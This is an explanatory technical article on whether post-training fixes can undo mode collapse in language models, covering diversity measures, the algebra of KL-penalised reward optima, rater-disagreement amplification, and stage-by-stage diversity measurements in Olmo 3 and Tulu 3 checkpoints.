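# Can changes made after pretraining undo mode collapse in language models?

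## Mode collapse, the stages of training, and where a fix can be applied

A language model shows mode collapse when its answers to one prompt concentrate on far fewer alternatives than some stated comparison, such as the answers people would give. A common example is a request for a metaphor about time. Many answers would work, such as a thief, a loan or a glacier. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made this request 50 times to each of 25 models, and the dominant group of answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test on 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river.

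Most accounts attribute mode collapse to the alignment stages, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue instead that models probably learn it earlier, in pretraining, and that alignment only reveals or magnifies it. If so, better alignment methods may not be enough to remove it. Whether they are right depends on how each stage of training changes the probabilities from which a model draws its answers.

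### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score *f* the probability exp(*f*) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible strings as a tree in which the assistant that users meet occupies only certain paths.

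If "river" has probability 0.8 after the words "Time is a", the model will produce it in about forty of fifty requests, though no response looks odd on its own.

Temperature and top-p change how the next token is sampled. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so odds of 4 to 1 for "river" over "thief" at temperature 1 become 2 to 1 at temperature 2. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which are common settings but can cause some of the sameness in such a test. If "river" already has probability 0.92, for example, it is the only token kept, and the model outputs it every time.

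### What each stage of training does

In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The penalty at each step is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a third of writers continued a passage with "river", the ideal probability for "river" is one third. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report that the main pretraining run for Olmo 3, an openly released model family, used 6 trillion tokens.

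Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same penalty, but the model now trains on example prompts paired with answers to imitate. It still learns to match frequencies in its training text, so much depends on where the answers come from. For the "Think" line of Olmo 3, the developers used about 2.3 million worked examples written by just two other models.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to those judgements and then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Both normally use a KL penalty of strength β to keep the model close to the reference model, the version it started from. Preference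 tuning no longer rewards matching frequencies for its own sake, so apart from the KL penalty, nothing discourages the model from giving its best-scoring answer every time.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. The program gives a second correct method the same reward as the first. Olmo 3's RLVR stage covers roughly 105,000 prompts and has no KL penalty.

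SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training, or alignment. They usually run in that order, but the "RL-Zero" versions of Olmo 3 go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which makes them useful for finding out which stage causes mode collapse.

### Collapse compared with what?

The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many river answers are therefore equally consistent with mode collapse and with a model that faithfully reproduces human habit. Only human answers to the same prompt could distinguish the two. The team ran a small pilot to collect some from crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 80.5%.

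*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines both terms relative to a target population. A model shows mode collapse if its answers coincide more often than the population's answers do, and over-dispersion if they coincide less often. The classification can therefore change with the target, since a model's answers may be less varied than its base model's but more varied than people's.

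Comparing a tuned model with its base version is also difficult in practice because a base model needs text to continue rather than a request. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of "random" numbers, gives the base model two worked examples followed by "A:" and writes the start of the tuned model's reply, so that a number must come next in both cases. If only the base model were prompted this way, differences between the two could come from forcing the answer into place as well as from training.

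"Collapse" can refer to three kinds of sameness. A model can repeat itself on one prompt. It can also give similar answers to different prompts, for example by steering every requested poem towards rhyme. Or separate models can give similar answers to each other, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. These do not always occur together. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, over 200 requests for a random integer from 1 to 100, three models each mostly repeated one number, but the number differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91%.

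Model collapse happens when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones, and rare cases drop out of the data. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur with only one model and one prompt. The two can reinforce each other, because a student model trained to imitate a teacher with a narrow range of answers, as in SFT on generated answers, learns the same narrow range.

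The practical effects of mode collapse depend on how the model is used. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. They also cite simulated survey respondents that get the averages right but lose the variation between people. On hard problems, a common tactic is to sample many solutions and keep one that passes a check, but *PRISM* (2026) notes that extra samples help less when they repeat the same solution patterns. On contested questions, a narrow model may give one perspective where several exist, and Rios-Sialer argues that the views of minorities are the most likely to disappear. Diversity isn't good in itself, though. When a sum has one right answer, any variation in the answers is error, which is why researchers are interested in quality-adjusted diversity, which counts variety only among answers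 that are correct or good enough.

### Four measures

Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average similarity between every two answers in a set. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two answers is 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when the answers are unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 merely because they answer the same prompt, while answers to unrelated prompts score around 0.11. If two river metaphors score 0.95 with each other and a thief metaphor scores 0.70 with each of them, the mean is 0.78. A mean near 0.8 is therefore not strong evidence of agreement, and it cannot show by itself how many ideas are present.

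The Vendi score turns a table of all pairwise similarities between answers into an effective number of distinct answers (formally, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the table divided by the number of answers). If four answers consist of two copies each of two wholly dissimilar texts, the score is 2. Partial similarity lowers the score, so one answer about a river and one about a thief, with a cosine similarity of 0.70, score about 1.5, although a reader would count two ideas.

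Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers match, calculated by summing the squared probabilities of the possible answers. An even split between "river" and "thief" gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the inverse, 2, is the effective number of choices. A split of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.68, or about 1.5 effective choices. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target population's to get a collision ratio. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the population. Long texts almost never match exactly, so for these they measure how similar two answers are instead of whether they match.

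Distinct-n measures only how varied the wording is. It divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. A model that expresses the same idea in different words each time will score well on distinct-n and badly on the other measures. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in story writing, where the vocabulary became more varied after post-training while the meanings converged.

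### The first reports

Informal reports of mode collapse began in 2022, soon after instruction tuning was introduced. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it favoured 97, whereas the older base model davinci spread its choices widely and only slightly favoured 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. A prompt imitating a Python interpreter, however, produced a fairly even spread of numbers.

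The post's title originally blamed RLHF, but its author then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, so human preferences shaped the data, but there was no reinforcement learning. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and the fixation on 97 did not recur.

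That is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of prompts, most of them about numbers, and on the spread of next-token probabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that this measure misses what users notice. A model can have many options open at each word and still end every story at a wedding party, and he found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than its predecessor's. His summary page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, suggests the problem persists because tuning often improves the single answer a casual user sees, while the loss of variety shows only across many answers.

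### Where a fix can be applied, and three separate claims

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence may be "difficult to mitigate through post-alignment interventions alone". People use "post-alignment" loosely, and the argument fits a broad sense of the term, in which a post-alignment intervention is any remedy that leaves pretraining unchanged. Taken literally, the term covers only what someone does with a finished model: fine-tuning it further, rewording the prompt, or changing the sampler. Developers apply many proposed remedies earlier, during alignment. They can widen the range of SFT examples, change the reward model, or add a term to the objective that rewards diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a strong KL penalty, mixed rewards and early stopping among the usual measures. If the narrowing really comes from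 pretraining, the argument applies to these remedies too, because none of them changes pretraining.

The more familiar division, between "inference-time" and "training-time" fixes, differs from the one used here because "training-time" groups pretraining with alignment. It does reflect who can apply a fix. Anyone can change a prompt, and anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, but only a developer with a very large budget can redo pretraining.

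Three claims tend to travel together in this debate, and they need different evidence.

One hypothesis is that collapse precedes preference tuning. To test it, researchers compare a model after SFT with the same model after DPO and RLVR. Fortier and colleagues find strong similarity already after SFT, but they acknowledge that SFT might have created the convergence or merely exposed it.

A stronger claim is that the collapse is already present in the base model. This could mean that the base model gives narrow answers whatever the prompt, but its varied plain completions are evidence against this. It could also mean latent convergence, in which the base model has a strong preference for one answer but shows it only in some contexts, such as when the prompt makes it speak as an assistant. Fortier and colleagues argue for latent convergence.

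Even if mode collapse originates in pretraining, it does not follow that later fixes cannot undo it. Post-training removes many base-model habits, such as answering a question with more questions, and it might also remove a preference for rivers. Later fixes could also fail if the collapse began in post-training, because alignment could make the alternatives so unlikely that no prompt brings them back. Karouzos and colleagues hold a similar view. They link the loss of diversity to the data used in post-training, but still conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot repair it. Fortier and colleagues call undoing the collapse "difficult", not impossible. A single trial in which a later change restores diversity without ruining the answers would disprove the claim that no later fix can work, while the failure of one fix would not show that others fail too.

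## What the training objectives imply: the mathematical results

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust a model to maximise a defined quantity, so we can calculate which probabilities would maximise it without training anything. If those probabilities still favour the starting model's narrow range of answers, optimising the same objective better won't widen that range. Most theoretical claims about mode collapse after RLHF depend on this short calculation.

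### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the tuned model's probability of answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability of the same answer, and r(y) its reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the tuned model to the reference model is the sum over all answers of p(y) log[p(y)/ref(y)], with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence:

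Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / ref(y)]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from p to p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

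Ideal tuning therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If one answer earns 0.2 more reward than another, tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², about 7.4. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### Equal rewards keep the reference model's ratios

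Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [ref(a) / ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

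RLVR often produces such ties, since every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.6, solves it by geometry with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.3. At β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 0.81, 0.135 and 0.055. As β shrinks towards zero, they approach 0.857, 0.143 and 0. Geometry has become more likely because probability has moved from wrong answers to correct ones, but algebra is still six times as likely as geometry.

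*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the reason by splitting the penalty into parts. One part penalizes the model for changing its overall chance of being correct, and the others penalize it for rearranging probability within the correct group and within the incorrect group. Raising the chance of being correct increases the reward, but moving probability from algebra to geometry only adds to the penalty, so the optimum leaves the balance between them unchanged.

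If the reward scores all good answers equally, any amount of ideal tuning therefore preserves the reference model's concentration on some of them. This gives some support to the view that preference tuning preserves narrowness that already existed, but it does not show that the narrowness came from pretraining. The reference model is usually the model after SFT, and the formula works the same way whether SFT or pretraining made that model favour rivers.

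### How much extra reward a rare answer needs

Two answers become equally likely when the ratio is 1, which requires the rarer answer's reward to exceed the other's by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities.

Suppose the reference model answers "river" with probability 0.87 and "glacier" with probability 0.01. The ratio is 87 and its natural logarithm is about 4.47, so the two answers are equally likely at the optimum if the reward for "glacier" is higher by 4.47β. At β = 0.1, that difference is about 0.45. If the remaining answers have the same reward as "river", then "river" and "glacier" each have a probability of about 47% at the optimum.

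A modest error in the bonus can replace one dominant answer with another. With β still at 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 leaves "river" about 4.3 times as likely as "glacier", while a bonus of 0.6 makes "glacier" about 4.6 times as likely as "river".

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a small simulation with two good answers. The more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The condition predicts that the optimum switches from the common answer to the rare one when β falls below about 0.132, and the simulated model switched as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Lowering β helped the rare answer only because that answer had the higher reward.

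The optimum can match any target distribution in principle, provided the reference model gives some probability to every answer in the target. Setting the reward to β log[target(y)/ref(y)] cancels the reference probability and leaves the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind to recover a two-peaked target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a related change to ordinary rewards. For answers above a quality threshold, they set the reward to a constant minus β log ref(y), which makes those answers equally likely at the optimum.

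The paper proves that collapse is the optimal solution to KL-penalised reinforcement learning under common settings: small β with unequal rewards, or equal rewards with a lopsided reference model. Despite its title, it does not prove that collapse must always happen. If the rewards tie and the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the good answers, the optimum keeps them all. Where the reference model is lopsided, a different reward can correct it. The reference probabilities needed for that correction are easy to compute, but it is harder to know which unusual answers are good enough to warrant it, particularly for poems or advice, which no program can check.

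### When raters disagree

Ties in reward are a special case, because when β is small, even a slight difference in reward has a large effect on the answers' probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely under the reference model.

Slocum and colleagues apply this to disagreement between people. RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the reward gap r(a) − r(b) equals the logarithm of the preference odds. Substituting this gap into the optimum gives each of the two answers a probability proportional to ref(y) × s(y)^(1/β), where s(y) is the share of raters who prefer it.

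If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, the preference odds are 4 to 1. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the optimal model at β = 0.1 has those odds raised to the tenth power, about a million to one, and gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, even a 51 to 49 split among raters becomes a split of roughly 98 to 2 in the model's answers.

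In this example, preference tuning causes the collapse by itself, because the reference model did not favour any response. The algebra also allows for collapse inherited from pretraining, and only measurement can show how much each source contributes.

The proof assumes exact optimisation and a reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences. With more than two answers, it also needs the Plackett–Luce model, under which each answer's chance of being a rater's favourite is proportional to exp(r). Circular preferences, where raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, don't fit this model. Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to synonyms, suggesting that the optimum would choose one of two equally good words nearly every time. This claim is stronger than their formula supports. If raters are evenly split, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two words, and a 51 to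 49 preference at β = 0.1 produces only a 60 to 40 split.

Some amplification may also be desirable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the preference dataset they use, and researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. When disagreement comes from error, favouring the majority filters out mistakes, as a vote would. But the formula treats real differences of opinion the same way, so minority views are lost too.

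### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it instead to maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as merely opposing that effect.

The second description fits better when the comparison is with no penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without a penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the answer the majority prefers, even if the majority is only 51%. The penalty softens this, but its single coefficient, β, scales two terms. Minus the KL divergence equals the tuned model's entropy, which rewards spread, plus the average of log ref(y) over its answers, which rewards answers the reference model made likely. A larger β therefore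 reduces the influence of the raters' majority and increases that of any lean the reference model already had. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning gives the two terms separate coefficients, so the optimum can flatten an inherited 87 to 1 ratio without a reward for any particular answer.

Xiao and colleagues focus on the effect of the reference model. At β = 1, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, but the reference model favours oranges by 99 to 1. The tuned model would then answer "oranges" about 98% of the time. At β = 0.1 it would answer "apples" about 98% of the time, so neither setting comes close to the raters' 70 to 30 split. At β = 1, the optimum matches the raters only when the reference model is neutral between the answers.

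The term "preference collapse" refers to the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards a minority preference. It follows directly if the reference model gives an answer zero probability, because tuning multiplies that probability by a finite factor and so leaves it at zero. The result holds even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling alone would not prevent it.

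Xiao and colleagues tested whether the extreme case occurs by drawing pairs of responses from reference versions of two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The relative probability of one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because token probabilities multiply, which makes a long response almost always far less likely than a short one. Two essays can differ in probability by a factor of a billion even when the model has no strong preference between their ideas. Xiao and colleagues also suggest length as a possible cause.

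### Other kinds of penalty

The penalty discussed so far, called reverse KL, averages over answers drawn from the tuned model. Forward KL averages over answers drawn from the reference model, so it is large when the tuned model almost never gives answers that the reference model often gave. Forward KL is reputed to preserve variety, so it is an obvious candidate for a fix.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward KL penalty is β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep the probability ratios they had in the reference model, as under reverse KL. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the f-divergences, a wider family of penalties. In their derivation, the optimal probability is still the reference probability times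 a factor that depends on the reward.

When rewards are unequal, forward KL causes less collapse than reverse KL but doesn't prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, all strategies other than the best have a combined probability of at most β(1 − q)/Δ, where q is the best strategy's reference probability and Δ is its smallest reward advantage over any other. If β is one hundredth of that advantage, the alternatives together have a probability below 1%. For two answers with equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, forward KL gives a split of about 95 to 5, compared with about 22,000 to 1 for reverse KL.

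*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes forward KL as the natural solution to mode collapse, but it uses the divergence differently from the results above. It aims to minimise the forward KL divergence between the model and a target distribution built from the rewards, whereas those results concern a forward KL penalty for leaving the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that following the gradient of the penalised objective is not the same as minimising a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. They also argue that a sufficiently flexible model that perfectly minimises either forward or reverse KL will reach the same target, so if the target is narrow, the model will be too.

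Skobelev and colleagues observe that such mechanisms persist as preference data grows. They come from the objective, and more data only makes the estimate of the same optimum more accurate.

### Typicality bias

If raters prefer conventional wording, the reward itself can favour answers that were already likely under the reference model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α log ref(y) plus noise, using a base model's probability for a text to measure how typical it is.

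The extra term changes the optimum in a simple way. Dividing α log ref(y) by β and exponentiating gives ref(y)^(α/β), which combines with the ref(y) already in the formula:

p*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers with equal true usefulness, relative probabilities depend only on a power of ref(y). If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The effect resembles sampling whole answers at a temperature below 1. Equal usefulness is a strong assumption, though Zhang and colleagues argue that approximate equality is enough and is common in creative writing.

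The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs of responses that share a prompt and a correctness score, and tests whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

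Both estimates are clearly above zero, but the size of the bias is less well established than its direction. The estimates can't go straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, a mild sharpening. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7, which would turn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into a 99% share for the first answer.

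Some of the estimated preference for typical text may also be a preference for good writing. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may well assign more probability to the clearer one. If so, removing the whole estimated preference from the reward would make responses worse.

The paper rightly claims only that typicality bias "may still drive mode collapse" even with a perfect reward model and optimiser. The online summary by Zhang, Yu and colleagues changes "may" to "will", but the algebra doesn't support that without a value for α/β and an uneven reference model. An even distribution raised to any power is still even, so typicality bias can only amplify a preference that already exists. This fits the argument that alignment amplifies a tendency already present before it. But the algebra also suggests a remedy during alignment, because a reward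 with α = −β would make the exponent zero and equally useful answers equally likely. The change to rewards that GX-Chen and colleagues propose does this for answers above their threshold.

### Answers that training never samples

The optimum depends on the reward of every possible answer, but reinforcement learning obtains rewards only for answers the model produces during training. So even a large bonus for "glacier" has no direct effect if the model never writes it.

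An answer with a probability of 0.01 appears about 160 times in 16,000 samples, which is plenty to learn from. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears 0.016 times on average, so it is absent from about 98% of such runs. In theory, this rarer answer could become as likely as one with a probability close to 1 if it earned 13.8β more reward, or 1.38 more at β = 0.1. But it would almost certainly never be sampled during training, and so would never receive that reward.

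*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every answer with nonzero probability if the reference model did, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That condition is too weak for a practical fix, because a model that answers "river" 99.9999% of the time can still meet it. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the same optimum but concludes that the update sharpens common modes and suppresses rare ones, because it multiplies the reference probabilities. This limits exploration to what the reference model already makes likely.

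Small batches can also miss methods that are less rare. In the earlier example, geometry was a correct method with probability 0.1. A batch of ten samples will contain no geometry about 35% of the time, and the updates from those batches can reward only algebra. The ideal optimum preserves the 6 to 1 ratio between the methods, but a run with small batches may drift away from it.

This limit is specific to training on the model's own samples. DPO can use preference pairs that include answers written by people or other models, and SFT can train the model on answers it would never have produced. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's collision probability approaches the target's as the model fits the target distribution more closely. Rewarding unusual answers on other prompts might also help, since all prompts share the same network weights. The formulas omit this effect because they treat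 each answer's probability as separately adjustable.

### Ideal optima and real training runs

The theorems describe the result of perfect optimisation. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact maximum. Real training runs stop earlier, often on purpose, so a model may keep much of its variety even when the objective's optimum is extreme. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but note that the objective itself remains biased.

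Some runs, such as Olmo 3's RLVR stage, leave out the penalty (β = 0). Every split between correct answers then earns the same maximum reward, so the objective has no unique optimum. The final balance between algebra and geometry depends on the starting point, the samples and the update rule. The result that equal rewards preserve the reference ratios does not apply in this case.

Training can also fail to reach the optimum of a penalised objective, even when that optimum is acceptable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied reference policies learned from demonstrations of a task. When the reference policy's choices became almost certain, the penalty and its gradients grew so large that training became unstable or stalled. These policies were not language models, so it is an open question whether a strongly collapsed language model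 would cause the same problem.

Xiao and colleagues derived a penalty whose optimum provably matches the reward model's preferences, but it worked badly in practice. OPT-1.3B trained with it had a perplexity of 2,343.56, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 2,300 tokens at every step, whereas ordinary RLHF gave about 7. They suggest that the objective did not exclude meaningless strings because these vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the reward model had not learned to score the meaningless ones properly. They had to restrict the penalty to responses that were already reasonably likely under the reference model.

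## Diversity measured stage by stage in openly released models

Researchers can measure how much variety a model loses at each stage of training when its developer releases checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Most developers publish only the finished model, sometimes with its base model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint after every main stage for its Tulu 3 models, which it built on Meta's base model Llama 3.1, and its Olmo 3 models, which it pretrained itself.

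To find the stage where diversity falls, a researcher samples many answers to the same prompts from each checkpoint and compares the checkpoints' diversity scores. Each checkpoint normally starts from the one before it, so the training in between must have caused any difference. But that training combines a method with a dataset, so a drop after DPO could come from DPO's objective or from the answer pairs the developer chose.

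Early comparisons of training stages linked the loss of diversity to the reward step. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text, using SFT and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. PPO made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning, both within a single prompt and across prompts. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also traced the loss to the reward step in creative tasks. Later, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) instead found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, and Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed a loss in reasoning tasks to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues object that none of these studies separated the effect of the training method from that of the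 training data.

### Similarity straight after supervised fine-tuning

Fortier and colleagues tested two sizes of each family. They took 100 open-ended prompts from the collection that Jiang and colleagues had assembled, sampled 50 answers per prompt with the same settings as that team, and computed the mean pairwise cosine similarity. The averages over all 100 prompts were:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
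|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT and that the later stages increase it only modestly. This fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3. The average distance between answers (1 minus the similarity) measures the variety that remains. DPO reduces that distance by 13% to 15% in the two Olmo models but by about a third in the two Tulu models, from 0.294 to 0.198 in the smaller one.

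Schaeffer and colleagues found a range of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers with different ideas. If that range holds for these 100 prompts, the smaller Tulu 3 model's starting average of 0.706, measured after SFT, is compatible with very little repetition of ideas. Olmo 3's averages are clearly higher.

Fortier and colleagues print one answer from each of the twelve checkpoints to a request for a metaphor involving time. All twelve compare time to a river, which supports the case for early convergence. The answers changed more when the prompt asked for three instrumental songs that suit a rainy night. The smaller Tulu model named songs by Orchestral Manoeuvres in the Dark, The Cure and R. Dean Taylor after SFT, then pieces by Satie, Debussy and Brian Eno after RLVR. These examples only illustrate the averages, since there is just one answer per checkpoint for each prompt.

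The same prompts tended to produce the most uniform answers at every stage. When Fortier and colleagues ranked the 100 prompts by how similar their answers were and compared the rankings at consecutive stages, the Spearman correlations ran from 0.870 to 0.994, where 1 means an identical order. DPO and RLVR therefore seem to raise the general level of similarity without changing which prompts produce the most similar answers. This fits the idea that later training amplifies an existing pattern. But part of the ranking probably reflects the prompts themselves. A request for a sentence ending in "apple" allows less variety than a request for a story, so answers written by people might produce a similar ranking.

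Fortier and colleagues left the base model out of this comparison because base models need special prompting, which would have confounded the results. The experiment can therefore show that similarity is high before DPO, but not how much SFT contributed. The prompts were also known to produce converging answers, so the averages do not describe open-ended requests in general.

The result supports the claim that collapse precedes preference tuning, in the sense that these models become less diverse before their own preference stage. However, according to Karouzos and colleagues, the SFT examples for Olmo 3's Instruct line include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had already tuned those models on human preferences, so a model trained to imitate them can pick up the effects of preference tuning during SFT.

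### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues did measure the base model. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model by three routes. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.

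They used 15 tasks covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions, with up to 817 prompts per task and 16 answers per prompt. Their main measure was the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the answers, after removing any written-out reasoning. The average over the 15 tasks changed as follows, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
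|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines finish at almost the same level of diversity, but the Think line loses nearly everything at SFT, while the Instruct line loses a large part at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. The Think examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from several sources. After SFT, the Think line had little diversity left for DPO to remove.

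Sampling settings do not explain losses of this size. All checkpoints ran at temperature 0.6, but the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Moving the base model from its recommended settings to the common ones cut the diversity of its answers by about 11%. The table therefore slightly understates how much less diverse the finished models are than the base model at its recommended settings.

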